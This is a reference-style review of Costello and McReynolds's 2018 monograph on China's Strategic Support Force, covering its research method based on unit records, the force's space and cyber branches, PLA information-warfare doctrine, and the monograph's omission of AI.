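# "China's Strategic Support Force: A Force for a New Era" (2018) by John Costello and Joe McReynolds

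## The monograph, its authors and the 2015 military reform

*China's Strategic Support Force: A Force for a New Era* is a monograph by John Costello and Joe McReynolds about the Strategic Support Force (SSF), the part of China's military that handled space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. The US National Defense University (NDU) published it in October 2018. Xi Jinping, China's leader, created the SSF on 31 December 2015 during a wide reform of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The SSF had one branch for space and another for cyber and related operations. China dissolved it in April 2024.

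Chinese officials disclosed little about the force, and outside analysts were unsure what it contained and whom it answered to. Costello and McReynolds tried to reconstruct its organisation from public records and to explain why China had built it.

### Publication and authors

The monograph is number 13 in China Strategic Perspectives, a series from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies. It has 55 pages of text and 145 endnotes, many of which cite Chinese newspapers, procurement notices and military textbooks.

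Costello and McReynolds presented a first version in Taipei on 17–18 November 2017, at a conference on the PLA that NDU and the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, sponsored with Taiwanese partners. Costello gave the next version, *China's Strategic Support Force* (2018), as testimony on 15 February 2018 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The finished monograph came out on 2 October. In February 2019 NDU posted nearly the same text as chapter 12 of *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA*, a book about the reform (Costello and McReynolds, 2019). A later work that cites the testimony, the monograph and the chapter is citing one investigation three times. Despite its later date, the chapter describes the force as Costello and McReynolds saw it in 2018.

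In his testimony, Costello urged US Cyber Command, which runs American military operations in computer networks, to prepare attacks that could "decapitate or dismantle" the SSF in a war, because so much of China's military depended on it. He warned that Chinese leaders might read such an attack as an attempt to disarm their nuclear forces, which relied on the SSF for reconnaissance and targeting.

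Both authors came to the subject through Chinese cyber operations. Costello, a Navy veteran who speaks Mandarin, had been an analyst at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. He had also helped congressional staff investigate the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management. After writing the monograph, he became a director at the Department of Homeland Security, the post he held when it was published. McReynolds was a cyber analyst at the contractor SOS International, where he studied Chinese network warfare and defence technology. He had edited *China's Evolving Military Strategy* (2016), and both men wrote chapters for it.

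Within weeks of the SSF's creation, Costello published *The Strategic Support Force* (2016) in China Brief, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. He had few sources other than interviews that Chinese officers and commentators had given to state media, and most of what he wrote about the force's composition was a forecast of which units would "likely" move. Two years later, he and McReynolds could check such forecasts against traces the units had left in public documents.

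Specialists soon drew on the monograph. The Jamestown Foundation's *The People's Liberation Army Strategic Support Force* (2019) listed it among six publications from which foreign analysts had pieced together a "coherent, albeit incomplete" picture of the force. Costello wrote or co-wrote at least three of the six, so the picture relied on rather few people's work. CIRA's notice of *China's Strategic Support Force* (2018) called the study a "landmark monograph", but CIRA employed McReynolds and had employed Costello. McReynolds later wrote a further chapter on the force with John Chen and Kieran Green. CIRA's *The PLA Strategic Support Force* announced the chapter, which covers communications and reconnaissance for Chinese operations near home and further abroad.

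In the general press, the Washington Free Beacon's *China's Strategic Force Gears Up for Space and Cyber War* reported on the study when it was released. Costello and McReynolds cited it in *Planned Obsolescence* (2024), a China Brief article in which they revised their account of why the force had existed. Joel Wuthnow, an NDU researcher who had peer-reviewed the monograph, disputed the revised account in *A New Step in China's Military Reform* (2025).

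### Two lessons from the Gulf War

Costello and McReynolds begin their history with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait within weeks. They write that Chinese planners drew two main lessons from the war.

The PLA concluded that information technology, spread through a whole military, could give overwhelming superiority. PLA writers paid particular attention to American satellites, which carried communications, guided forces and found targets, and came to treat the use of such satellites as a measure of how modern a war was. China set out to "informationize" its forces, building them around networks and sensors, and the PLA called the kind of war it now expected "informationized war". *The Creation of the PLA Strategic Support Force and Its Implications*, a RAND report by Pollpeter, Chase and Heginbotham (2017), describes how the PLA's official guidance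 changed to match. From 1993 the guidance spoke of local wars under high-technology conditions, from 2004 of local wars "under conditions of informatization", and from 2015 of "informatized local wars" ("informatization" and "informatized" translate the same Chinese root).

The other lesson was that the United States depended on this technology and that an enemy could exploit that dependence. A weaker military could not match American aircraft or ships, but it might disable a few critical points in space, computer networks or the radio spectrum that American forces relied on. Chinese writers described this as a way to "overcome the superior with the inferior". According to Costello and McReynolds, by the end of the 1990s the PLA had worked out the basic concepts that still guided its information warfare forces in 2018.

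The two lessons conflict because as China follows the first, it acquires the weakness described in the second. Costello made this point to the commission when he explained why one force should both supply the PLA with information and attack others' information systems. He said this arrangement would keep the military's reliance on networks and satellites from outgrowing its ability to defend them. The two jobs he and McReynolds assign to the SSF, information support and information operations, correspond closely to the two lessons.

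### Why the units were scattered

During the 2000s China built much of the equipment these ideas called for. It launched Beidou satellites for regional navigation, along with surveillance and communications satellites. In January 2007 it destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile. Its military hackers were notorious abroad from the middle of the decade, and by 2009 its electronic warfare units had a basic ability to jam American satellite navigation and communications.

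The organisation behind all this hardly changed. Four general departments (Staff, Political, Logistics and Armament) ran the PLA, and the relevant units were spread across three of them. Costello and McReynolds attribute this to the PLA's practice of grouping units by type of task (reconnaissance, attack or defence) more than by the domain in which they worked. In cyber operations, for example, the General Staff's Third Department broke into foreign networks to collect intelligence, its Fourth Department planned and carried out network attacks, and its Informatization Department handled much of the defence of the PLA's own systems.

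This division was awkward for network warfare. An attacker has to find a flaw in the enemy's software, turn it into a usable tool and maintain access, in peacetime as well as in war. But the people who held the access belonged to a different department from those responsible for attacking. A war would have made the problem worse, because a large information campaign would have required three general departments and the regional commands to coordinate on a scale they had never tried, just as fighting broke out.

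Responsibility for space was similarly divided. The General Armament Department launched and controlled satellites, while different parts of the General Staff used them for reconnaissance, communications and mapping. Pollpeter and colleagues report that senior engineers complained that too many separate chains of command had slowed the space programme's response to the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake. Air force analysts argued that their service should take over military space because it was the most technical branch and air forces abroad did the same. The missile force also wanted the space mission, which went instead to the new SSF.

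### The 2015 reform

The SSF was part of a much larger reorganisation. Xi dissolved the four general departments and moved most of their functions into 15 offices under an enlarged Central Military Commission (CMC), the party body that he chairs and that commands the PLA. The operational units for space, cyber and electronic warfare went to the SSF instead.

| General department | Successor under the CMC | Main units that went to the SSF |
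|---|---|---|
| Staff | Joint Staff Department | Signals and cyber intelligence, network attack, electronic warfare, some satellite units |
| Armament | Equipment Development Department | Launch sites, satellite tracking and control |
| Political | Political Work Department | A psychological warfare base |
| Logistics | Logistics Support Department | None that the monograph identifies |

As Costello told the commission, the General Staff Department had served as the joint headquarters for the whole PLA, the headquarters of the army, and the administrator of strategic units such as the cyber forces. The reform gave the army its own headquarters and left the Joint Staff Department with joint command.

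Xi also replaced seven military regions, which army officers had dominated, with five theater commands. Each directs army, navy and air force units together in its own part of the country and the seas beyond. The slogan for the new division of labour is "CMC leads, theaters fight, and services build." The services recruit, train and equip their forces, work the PLA calls "force construction," while the theater commands plan and conduct operations. The CMC supervises both through separate chains of command, an administrative one to the services and an operational one to the theaters.

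Wuthnow gives three purposes for the reform as a whole. Xi wanted commanders who could run joint operations without interference from service headquarters. He wanted to break up power centres prone to corruption, especially the general departments. He also wanted the PLA to make better use of civilian industry and resources. Costello and McReynolds compare the reform with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which moved US forces towards joint command.

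The SSF did not fit the slogan, because it both built its own forces, as a service does, and conducted operations. It answered directly to the CMC, not to the theater commands. Only the Rocket Force, which holds China's nuclear missiles, had a comparable position. Costello and McReynolds suggest that the leadership thought both forces' weapons too important to hand to regional commanders, though they allow that the arrangement might be temporary. The reform was still in progress when they wrote. The PLA planned to settle the top-level structure first and then rearrange lower units, with the whole programme running to 2020.

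### The central thesis

Costello and McReynolds write that the SSF's structure was "first and foremost intended to create synergies between disparate information warfare capabilities". The PLA would use the combined capabilities for particular strategic missions that Chinese leaders expected to decide future major wars. Other observers had often described the SSF as a way to streamline China's information warfare forces. Costello and McReynolds accept that it brought gains in efficiency, but they call these "incremental" and deny that they were the main reason for creating the force.

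The monograph's discussion of targeting suggests what such a synergy might be. A force that spies on an enemy's networks can see which points in them matter most. If the same force also plans attacks, it can compare a cyber attack or jamming with a missile strike on each point, and judge whether keeping a source of intelligence is worth more than the damage an attack using it would do. Separate departments could share this information, but only slowly, and each would have its own reasons to withhold it.

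There is little direct evidence for this claim about intentions. Costello and McReynolds describe Xi's remarks on the force as "almost comically circumspect", since he affirmed little more than that it was strategic and that it gave support. They infer its purpose from its structure and from Chinese military writing. Some Chinese commentary of the time fits the efficiency explanation better. Shao Yongling, a senior colonel who taught at a Rocket Force college, said in January 2016 that the services' separate support units had led to "overlapping functions and repeat investment", according to China Brief. Another commentator, whom the monograph cites, gave duplication and rivalry over money in foreign militaries as the reason for building a single force.

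Costello's emphasis had also shifted since 2016, when he stressed that the new force would reduce the army's influence and make its most advanced units available to the navy, air force and missile force. He called the change "less of an institutional change and more of an administrative paper-shuffle", because the General Staff's units had long operated apart from the regular army.

The case for synergy looks strongest for cyber, electronic and psychological warfare, which Ye Zheng, an influential PLA theorist, proposed combining in one force in 2012. Adding space is harder to explain this way. PLA writers treated satellites and computer networks as extensions of one another, but Costello and McReynolds found no clear precedent in Chinese strategic writing for putting space and cyber forces into one organisation. They think the PLA took the idea from US Strategic Command, which was then responsible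 for both fields. The PLA may have borrowed the model in search of synergy, but the borrowing does not show that Chinese planners had worked out what the two forces would do together.

### RAND's earlier report

Pollpeter and colleagues published their RAND report on 10 November 2017, a week before the Taipei conference. They wrote it for the US Air Force, concentrating on space and giving less attention to cyber and electronic warfare. They named the SSF's two main branches and most of its senior officers, so the basic outline of the force was public before the monograph appeared. Costello and McReynolds covered the whole organisation, including psychological warfare, and gave much more attention to its place in the chain of command.

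The two studies differ on that last point. Pollpeter and colleagues concluded that the SSF was not a service, because the PLA had named it a "force", its officers came mostly from the army with some from the navy and air force, and photographs showed no separate SSF uniform. They could not tell whom it reported to, but suggested that it might answer to the Joint Staff Department in peacetime and lend its units to the theater commands in war. They thought the force existed mainly to help others fight, but might one day become a service with its own campaigns.

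Costello and McReynolds call the SSF "service-like" and say it has strategic missions of its own under the CMC. They had somewhat better evidence about its command than the RAND team. Costello cites a Chinese book on theater command that supports the view that the SSF reports directly to the CMC, and he and McReynolds found army, navy and air force headquarters under the theater commands but none for the SSF. The RAND team relied heavily on press reports, officers' biographies and television footage of Xi's visit to the force in August 2016. Costello and McReynolds also used such material, but their main evidence was the addresses, telephone numbers and code numbers of individual units.

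## What unit records show about the force's structure

Addresses and telephone numbers were useful evidence because the PLA built few organisations from scratch in the first stage of its reform. It mostly took existing ones whole, renamed them and gave them new superiors, while their key staff, addresses and telephone numbers stayed the same. Costello called this a "bricks not clay" approach in China Brief in December 2016, and he and McReynolds based the monograph's research on it.

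### How the method worked

Even secretive military units leave public records when they hire builders, recruit graduate students and publish research. Costello and McReynolds searched hundreds of tenders, contracts, articles and research papers for units whose name or parent organisation had changed while some other identifying detail stayed the same. If an address belonged to a General Staff unit before the reform and to an SSF unit afterwards, the two were probably the same unit. They used clusters of such matches to work out which organisations had moved, and where.

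In public documents the PLA often replaces a unit's true name with a five-digit number, its Military Unit Cover Designator. It assigns these numbers in blocks. The SSF's block ran from 32001 to 32099, between the block for units directly under the CMC (31001 to 31999) and the army's, which starts at 32100. Analysts could therefore place a unit in the SSF from a notice that mentioned only "Unit 32020". Costello and McReynolds also took a new number as a sign that the PLA had settled a unit's structure, grade and chain of command, and an old number as a hint that more changes were coming. After Western analysts identified the block, the cyber-intelligence firm Wapack Labs used it in its own searches.

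Costello and McReynolds assumed that most units kept doing the work they had done before joining the SSF, which let them describe the force's parts from Chinese writing older than the force. The records therefore mainly establish where a unit belonged, while much of the account of what it did there comes from material written before 2016.

Unit records indicate that the headquarters of the General Staff's old Fourth Department, which handled electronic warfare and network attack, went to the CMC rather than the SSF. The headquarters stood at 226 North Middle Fourth Ring Road in Beijing. In December 2016 a decorating company announced a contract with Unit 31003 at that address, and in June 2017 a tender for refurbishing staff housing gave the same address for a "Network-Electronic Bureau". Unit 31003 was therefore very probably the new bureau, which was the old headquarters renamed, and its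 number falls in the block of unit numbers assigned to the CMC.

Costello and McReynolds place the bureau more specifically, in the CMC's Joint Staff Department. The two notices do not confirm this, because the CMC's block covers all its offices and the tender's title has three X's before the bureau's name. But the Joint Staff Department succeeded the General Staff, so it was the obvious place for the bureau.

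In December 2016, Costello thought the SSF might form a third branch, for electronic warfare, around the Fourth Department. In the 2018 monograph, he and McReynolds judged this unlikely because the department's headquarters had gone elsewhere. They added that the department may have been too small to justify its own branch.

Unit designators can mislead. Before the reform, the 311 Base, the PLA's psychological warfare unit, had a number from the General Staff's block, although it belonged to the General Political Department. A search confined to the SSF's block would also have missed some of the force's largest units. In the Jamestown Foundation's 2019 update, Adam Ni and Bates Gill list the Jiuquan, Taiyuan and Xichang launch centres under numbers beginning with 63. By the monograph's reasoning, these numbers would mean that the PLA had still not finished reorganising the centres, though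 some of the sources they cite for the numbers date from 2014 and 2015.

The monograph's endnotes cite evidence for many units, including Unit 31003, so readers can check individual cases but not the whole inventory. According to the first endnote, sources on specific units are available "to qualified researchers upon request". A few citations are to Google's cached copies of web pages, which were temporary.

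### What the Joint Staff Department kept

In China Brief in early 2016, Costello predicted that the General Staff's intelligence department and the entire Informatization Department, which ran communications, would probably join the SSF. The records showed that both had stayed in the central staff and transferred only their satellite units to it.

| Former General Staff organ | Successor in the Joint Staff Department | What the SSF received |
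|---|---|---|
| First Department (operations) | Operations Bureau; Battlefield Environment Support Bureau | The station managing military use of Beidou |
| Second Department (intelligence) | Intelligence Bureau | Aerospace Reconnaissance Bureau |
| Third Department (signals and cyber intelligence) | None | Almost certainly the whole department |
| Fourth Department (electronic warfare, network attack) | Network-Electronic Bureau | A research institute and at least some operational units |
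| Informatization Department (communications, network defence) | Information and Communications Bureau | The main station for communications satellites |

Under this division of responsibilities, the SSF received what the PLA calls technical reconnaissance, the collection of signals, cyber and other technical intelligence to support operations. The Joint Staff Department's Intelligence Bureau kept human intelligence and the analysis that combines all sources for senior commanders.

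The SSF shared cyber and electronic warfare with other parts of the PLA. Costello and McReynolds found a joint "network-electronic countermeasure" unit at the national level and smaller counterparts in the theater commands. They think the SSF handled national, strategic operations while the services and theaters kept units for their own battles, with the Network-Electronic Bureau supervising all of them. They could not identify the office that passed the CMC's operational orders to the SSF, but their best candidates were the Joint Staff Department's Operations Bureau and its Joint Operations Command Center.

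### The Space Systems Department

The space branch is the best documented part of the force. Most of it came from the General Armament Department, whose five numbered test bases for space all moved to the SSF. Three were launch centres. Jiuquan, the oldest and largest, was the only one that launched astronauts. Taiyuan launched satellites into low and sun-synchronous orbits, and Xichang launched them into the much higher geosynchronous orbit. The fourth base, at Xi'an, ran the network of ground stations that track and control satellites, and the fifth operated the tracking ships. The branch also had a newer launch site for heavy rockets at Wenchang and the flight control centre in Beijing.

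The General Staff supplied the units that used satellites for reconnaissance, communications and navigation. The evidence for these transfers is often a report about a single person or event. In April 2016, for example, a Chinese news site reported that Zhou Zhixin, head of the Aerospace Reconnaissance Bureau, now led "a certain bureau" in the SSF. Costello and McReynolds inferred that the bureau had moved with him. Their source for the transfer of a navigation station is an observatory's report on a planned astronomy satellite.

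One unit, the 35th Base in Wuhan (Unit 32020), seemed to be new. It had a higher number than any earlier base and appeared to manage military Beidou satellites and some mapping work. Ni and Gill, however, treat it as the same organisation as the old navigation station. If they are right, the 35th Base was another existing unit with a new name.

Rachael Burton and Mark Stokes (2018) published a parallel study, *The People's Liberation Army Strategic Support Force: Leadership and Structure*, a week before the monograph came out. They also concluded that the force was meant to bring together the people who launch and control satellites and the people who use them, though they warned that their sources were limited.

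The space branch's role in human spaceflight and anti-satellite weapons remained unclear. The office in charge of human spaceflight stayed with the CMC's Equipment Development Department, perhaps because China did not want the programme to look military, yet Ni and Gill list the astronaut corps under the SSF. Costello and McReynolds could not establish who held China's anti-satellite weapons. They note that the PLA launched a DN-3 anti-satellite missile from Jiuquan in August 2017, which may point to the SSF, but another service could have used the site. According to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's summary of the RAND report, the space branch had at least the co-orbital mission, in which one satellite attacks another, but other parts of the PLA may have kept the ground-launched missiles. RAND inferred the branch's role from its other functions, not from a record of who held the weapons.

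### The Network Systems Department

The SSF's other branch was essentially the Third Department with a new name and a higher grade. It kept the department's headquarters and its division into bureaus, twelve of which were for technical reconnaissance. Wapack Labs (2016) had reached the same conclusion that December, after finding former Third Department elements under the new branch.

Some of the monograph's evidence comes from unlikely sources. A 2017 paper on battlefield data lists its author's affiliation as the Fifth Bureau of the SSF's "Third Department". A catalogue of postgraduate entrance exams listed the 56th Research Institute, which works on advanced computing, under the Network Systems Department. Costello and McReynolds cite a report on a primary school's sports day as evidence of the 57th Research Institute's move.

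The evidence is patchier for individual bureaus. Costello and McReynolds write that they could fully confirm the transfer of only three of the twelve, which they attribute to incomplete public data. Yet their table of units marks only the Seventh Bureau as "transferred" and the other eleven as "assessed", including the Fifth, despite the 2017 paper. Wapack Labs separately identified the Eighth. Ni and Gill later named the Second, Fourth, Eighth and Twelfth, partly from Chinese-language news reports and partly from the monograph itself.

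Together, these sources name six of the twelve bureaus. The conclusion that the whole department transferred is well supported, even without proof for each bureau, because its headquarters and research institutes had also moved. The Twelfth Bureau is a special case because it intercepted satellite communications, and Costello and McReynolds allow that it might have gone to the space branch.

The Fourth Department's contribution is harder to establish. Costello and McReynolds say that its network attack forces appear to have joined the SSF, but the example they give in their endnote is a 2017 list of candidates for membership in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They cite the same list for the transfer of the 54th Research Institute, which developed electronic and network countermeasures. A scientist's affiliation with a research institute is weak evidence about the units that would carry out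 attacks.

Costello and McReynolds are inconsistent about the electronic warfare brigades. They write that none of the Fourth Department's old brigades, detachments and stations "has been visibly accounted for", but their table marks the brigade at Beidaihe and its detachment near Shanghai as transferred, and the brigade at Langfang as only assessed to have transferred. They still call it a "near certainty" that some or all of these units moved. That judgement is reasonable, since Chinese media had mentioned electronic countermeasure brigades in the SSF and the Fourth Department had controlled almost all of the PLA's strategic electronic warfare.

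Putting the two departments' units under one headquarters served the PLA's long-standing aim of integrating network and electronic warfare. But Costello and McReynolds describe the integration as "notional" as of 2018, because the PLA had renamed and realigned units without yet combining their staff, systems or culture. The two departments had trained and promoted their officers separately. A unit's address or designator can show that espionage and attack units had come under the same command, but not that they shared targets or tools. Costello and McReynolds expected foreign observers to have trouble following the next stage of reform, because changes inside units would leave fewer public signs.

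### Psychological warfare and network defence

Costello and McReynolds traced the 311 Base to the SSF mainly through its personnel. Mei Huabo was still the base's political commissar in August 2016, and by December news reports identified him as political commissar of an unnamed SSF base. The researcher Mou Shan published in 2014 as an employee of China Huayi Broadcasting Company, the base's commercial cover, and in 2016 listed his affiliation as "a certain department" of the SSF.

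This is good evidence that the base had joined the force, but it doesn't show where the base sat within it. In their summary, Costello and McReynolds put psychological warfare in the Network Systems Department. In the body of the monograph, they call the base's position unclear and suggest that it falls under either that department or the SSF's own Political Work Department. This more cautious account fits the evidence better. They also found a single mention of an SSF "Eastern Base", on a university's website, and wondered whether the force was setting up regional bases to match the theater commands.

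In 2018 the SSF lacked network defence, one of the three functions that PLA theorists wanted to unite. Costello had expected in 2016 that it would soon join espionage and attack in the new branch. Two years later he and McReynolds found it still under the Joint Staff Department, at a Network Security Defense Center within the Information Support Base, which ran the PLA's main communications networks. The PLA later moved the mission. The defence centre protected only the military's own networks, and Costello and McReynolds found no SSF unit responsible for defending civilian ones.

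### The puzzle of equal grades

The PLA gives each organisation and officer one of 15 grades. An organisation's grade, more than its commander's rank, determines whom it can command. The SSF had the same grade as a theater command. Its Staff Department was one grade lower and would normally direct the force's operational branches. But the Space Systems Department and the Network Systems Department appeared to have that same lower grade, which limited the Staff Department's power to give them orders.

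Costello and McReynolds offer a bureaucratic explanation. Many of the launch bases already had corps leader grade, so the space branch needed a higher grade to command them. The only grade between theirs and the SSF's was the one the Staff Department held. Demoting the bases would have hurt the careers of senior space officers, who already had fewer posts to move into because of the merger.

The arrangement may also have been deliberate, so that each branch could train its own officers and develop its own equipment while the Staff Department ran operations that needed both branches. Or it may have been temporary. Ni and Gill found the same equality of grades in May 2019, more than three years after the arrangement began, and concluded that the branches probably reported straight to the SSF's headquarters. But the reform was due to run until 2020, so the arrangement could still have been a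 temporary compromise.

### The American model

Unit records can show that the PLA put space and cyber forces under one commander, but not why. Costello and McReynolds believe the PLA took US Strategic Command as its model, and the only evidence they cite for this is Costello's conversations with one unnamed PLA source. Costello calls the source "credible" and describes the person as having direct knowledge of the thinking behind the reform.

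The SSF and US Strategic Command had similar missions but different structures. Strategic Command coordinated units that belonged to the US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, and was also responsible for nuclear operations and missile defence. The SSF owned its units and held no nuclear missiles. Costello and McReynolds acknowledge these differences and call the SSF only "partly modeled" on the American command. Chinese planners may have borrowed the American grouping of missions, but they could also have chosen it for their own reasons, so the claim that they borrowed it depends on how far one trusts Costello's source.

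## What Chinese military writings say about the force's purpose, and where AI enters

Costello and McReynolds could not tell from unit records what the SSF was for, so they turned to Chinese military books and articles. They concluded that it had two roles. The first, "strategic information support", was to supply the rest of the PLA with intelligence, communications and navigation. The second, "strategic information operations", was to attack the enemy's ability to use information. The space branch did most of the first and the cyber branch most of the second, though both collected intelligence.

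Much of the argument rests on three books. One is *Lectures on the Science of Information Operations* (2013) by Ye Zheng, the theorist who had proposed a combined information warfare force. The other two are editions of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook on how China expects to fight. The Academy of Military Science, which helps write PLA doctrine, published one in 2013, and China's National Defense University published the other in 2015. All three books are older than the force, so they are evidence of what PLA theorists wanted, not of what the SSF did. The theorists' ideas may have reached the force, since its first commander, Gao Jin, had been president of the academy.

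### Information support

In January 2016 Gao said the SSF would raise an "information umbrella" over the military. He never explained the phrase. Costello and McReynolds inferred its likely meaning from the units he commanded, and they list five functions.

| Function | What the force would provide |
|---|---|
| Centralising technical intelligence | A single manager for satellite imagery and intercepted signals, which separate departments had handled |
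| Supporting theater commands | Coverage beyond the range of the theaters' own drones, aircraft and coastal radar |
| Enabling power projection | Surveillance, communications and navigation for operations far from China |
| Supporting space and nuclear defence | Tracking of objects in space, which anti-satellite weapons and missile defence both require |
| Enabling joint operations | A common intelligence picture for all the services |

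Long-range missile strikes show how much other forces depended on this support. The Rocket Force owned and fired most of the missiles. But to hit a ship far out at sea, the PLA must find it, confirm what it is and send its position to the launch unit. The missile may need navigation data in flight, and afterwards commanders need to know whether it hit. Costello and McReynolds say the SSF had a part in every step. Its satellites could also record the radar emissions, heat and appearance of foreign ships and aircraft over long periods, which would make them easier to recognise in a war.

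The evidence for this role is fairly good, because satellite units joined the force and some of the supporting Chinese statements date from after its creation. Xi spoke at its founding of sharing information and merging intelligence among the services. But owning the satellites did not guarantee that a missile unit would get its data in time. Costello and McReynolds say the benefits depended on how well the PLA could connect systems and procedures that had developed separately.

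Costello and McReynolds attribute the idea of space forces as a "strategic brace support" to the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, but their endnote cites the 2001 edition. If the endnote is right, the idea is much older than the reform.

The PLA has since dissolved the SSF and divided its support role. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reorganizes Space Information Support and Assurance Mission* (2026), the new Information Support Force (ISF) has probably taken over communications, including satellite links. It may continue to share other space support with the Aerospace Force, formerly the SSF's space branch, and with civilian operators.

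### Information dominance

The goal of the SSF's other role was "information dominance", the ability to use information in a conflict while denying its use to the enemy. Armed forces collect and send most of their information through space, computer networks and the electromagnetic spectrum. If they lose access to these, their "system of systems" stops working. The PLA uses this term for the sensors, command posts, communications links and weapons that a modern military combines into a whole.

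The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* therefore calls for space, cyber and electronic attacks to "paralyze the enemy's operational system of systems" early in a conflict. The enemy might then still have most of its ships and aircraft but be unable to coordinate them. Ye wanted to add long-range precision missiles to these attacks, a combination he called integrated information and firepower warfare.

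Protecting China's own systems matters just as much. Wuthnow describes a PLA concept called "system destruction warfare", in which the side that best preserves its own systems while destroying the other's is likely to win. PLA doctrine counts information dominance as one of "three dominances" needed for victory. Wuthnow lists the other two as air and sea, while Costello and McReynolds list them as air and space. They also note that many modern militaries want information dominance, so the goal alone does not explain why China built an unusual force to pursue it.

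### Joining network and electronic warfare

A more specific reason for the force's design was "integrated network and electronic warfare", a theory that Dai Qingmin, then head of the General Staff's Fourth Department, developed in the early 2000s. Its premise was that information technology had merged computer networks and the electromagnetic spectrum into a single battlefield. A radio link between two computers, for example, can be both jammed and hacked, so the units that do each should plan together.

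Dai also had an institutional interest in the theory. Costello and McReynolds describe it as his department's side of a "turf war" with the Third Department, which ended with Dai's Fourth Department in control of network attack. PLA officers who write about who should control a mission can also be trying to win that mission, so their theory may not be a neutral account of military needs.

Merging the two departments' units in the SSF also put espionage and attack under one command. Espionage and attack rely on the same hidden access to networks and can interfere with each other if nobody coordinates them. That access needs constant upkeep because the enemy keeps changing its defences. Costello and McReynolds, citing Ye, call this a state of "perpetual mobilization".

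The merger applied only to the military. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, had its own cyber operations, and the PLA had strongly resisted coordinating with civilian authorities. Costello and McReynolds think the lack of coordination deprived both organisations of useful reconnaissance and technical skill.

In the system Ye described in 2013, espionage and attack would have come under one commander only in wartime, when the PLA would have formed an "information operations group". This temporary joint command would have had subordinate groups for cyber warfare, electronic warfare, psychological warfare, electronic countermeasures for air defence, and information support. The SSF put many of the same specialists together in peacetime so that they could plan campaigns before a war.

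The PLA might still have needed a wartime group of this kind to command both the SSF and the services' and theaters' own cyber and electronic warfare units, so Costello and McReynolds do not treat the SSF as a permanent version of one. They found no such group in the new command structure, so it remained unclear how the SSF would fit into a national wartime command.

### The expected course of a conflict

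Costello and McReynolds expected the PLA to rely on different kinds of information warfare as a conflict developed. Before a crisis, psychological and electronic warfare would raise the political and military risks for an opponent. Jamming is useful as a warning because it is less drastic than a missile strike and does not use up secret access to a network, as a cyber attack might.

If Chinese leaders decided that war was unavoidable, they would probably open it with cyber attacks and precision missile strikes together. Both favour the side that moves first, though their effects may be unreliable or short-lived. In the best case for China, each would make the other more effective, and together they would paralyse the enemy before it could respond. Chinese writings suggest that this combination is possible only once China has "verifiably achieved information dominance", yet the attacks are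 also supposed to secure that dominance. Costello and McReynolds do not explain how commanders would verify it before attacking.

In a longer war, cyber operations would matter less. Electronic warfare would make it harder for the enemy to collect and process intelligence as its forces came within range of Chinese weapons, and missile strikes would become dominant. Psychological operations would sustain morale at home and weaken the enemy's will to fight.

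Costello and McReynolds give less evidence for the later parts of this sequence. They cite a 2006 textbook on military campaigns and Ye's book for the general idea that each discipline matters most at a different stage. They cite Ye again for the combined opening attack, but give no source for the account of a longer war. The full sequence is better understood as their reconstruction than as a known PLA plan.

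### Ye Zheng's four principles

Costello and McReynolds say that no truly authoritative insider's account of Chinese information warfare is public. They rely on Ye because his book is comprehensive, and they take four principles from it:

- **Information operations are offence-oriented.** Their main purpose is to disrupt the enemy's system of systems while keeping one's own intact.
- **They are also offence-dominant.** An attacker has the advantage, especially early on, because secret access and surprise lose much of their value once used.
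- **Preparation depends on timing more than place.** An army prepares to attack by massing at a border, but a cyber force does so by entering foreign networks in peacetime.
- **An information advantage can buy space and time.** Better intelligence, or code already planted in an enemy's systems, could delay the enemy's forces and give China longer to act.

The second principle helps explain why cyber attacks matter most at the start of the expected sequence. Because of the third, a government that finds Chinese code in a military network may not be able to tell whether it is there for peacetime espionage or to prepare for war.

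PLA theorists believe these principles hold for every country's armed forces, according to Costello and McReynolds, who find the resulting view of information warfare "remarkably similar" to the American one. The two countries differ more in what they fear and how they organise their forces.

### The contrast with US Cyber Command

The PLA had kept its spies and attackers apart and was trying to combine them. US Cyber Command had instead developed alongside the National Security Agency and needed enough independence to plan its own operations without losing the agency's expertise and access. Cyber Command also defended American military networks, a task the SSF did not have in 2018.

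The SSF covered a wider range of warfare than its American counterparts, which Costello and McReynolds explain partly by recent history. Since the Cold War, the United States had mostly fought insurgents and weaker states, against which it could treat space, cyber and electronic warfare as separate specialities. China was preparing for an enemy whose long-range strikes depended on satellites and networks. Its leaders also feared that foreign manipulation of information could threaten Communist Party rule, so they took more interest in psychological operations. In this account, American officials saw cyber attacks mainly as a way to destroy and disrupt until Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election.

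The monograph overstates parts of its comparison between the SSF's cyber branch and Cyber Command. Its executive summary lists space and "kinetic" operations, meaning physical attacks, among the cyber branch's responsibilities. The body of the text attributes a similar list to the SSF as a whole, which fits the unit records better, since space had its own branch. Costello and McReynolds also cite psychological warfare as a difference between the cyber branch and Cyber Command, although they were unsure whether the psychological warfare base belonged to that branch.

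### Theory and practice

The case for the information operations role relies more on old texts than the case for information support does. Its section of the monograph cites only one Chinese source published after the force was created, an October 2016 journal article on command in cyberspace. Costello and McReynolds acknowledge a larger problem, which is that PLA planners' theories "have not yet been tested". The planners had little experience of weighing espionage against attack and few real wars to learn from, and they did not appear to have a doctrine for using force in cyberspace.

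Later evidence suggests that the SSF did not put all of this theory into practice. Wuthnow writes that its space and cyber forces kept doing the same work from the same places, with little coordination between them. The paper's account of what the PLA intended could still be right, and Wuthnow thinks reformers may have hoped for closer cooperation.

### Where artificial intelligence enters

The monograph is about informationized war and does not discuss "intelligentized" war, the PLA's term for an expected next stage of warfare in which artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems are central. The closest it comes is the phrase "intelligent analysis" in the title of the 2017 paper on battlefield data, which Costello and McReynolds cite only for its author's unit affiliation.

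The monograph does not discuss AI, although sources on the Chinese military's interest in it were available before publication. In 2016 the PLA journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on what a computer's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol meant for military command. Kania (2017) examined China's plans for military AI in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, ten months before the monograph appeared. The omission reflects Costello and McReynolds's choice of subject and is not evidence that the SSF had no interest in AI.

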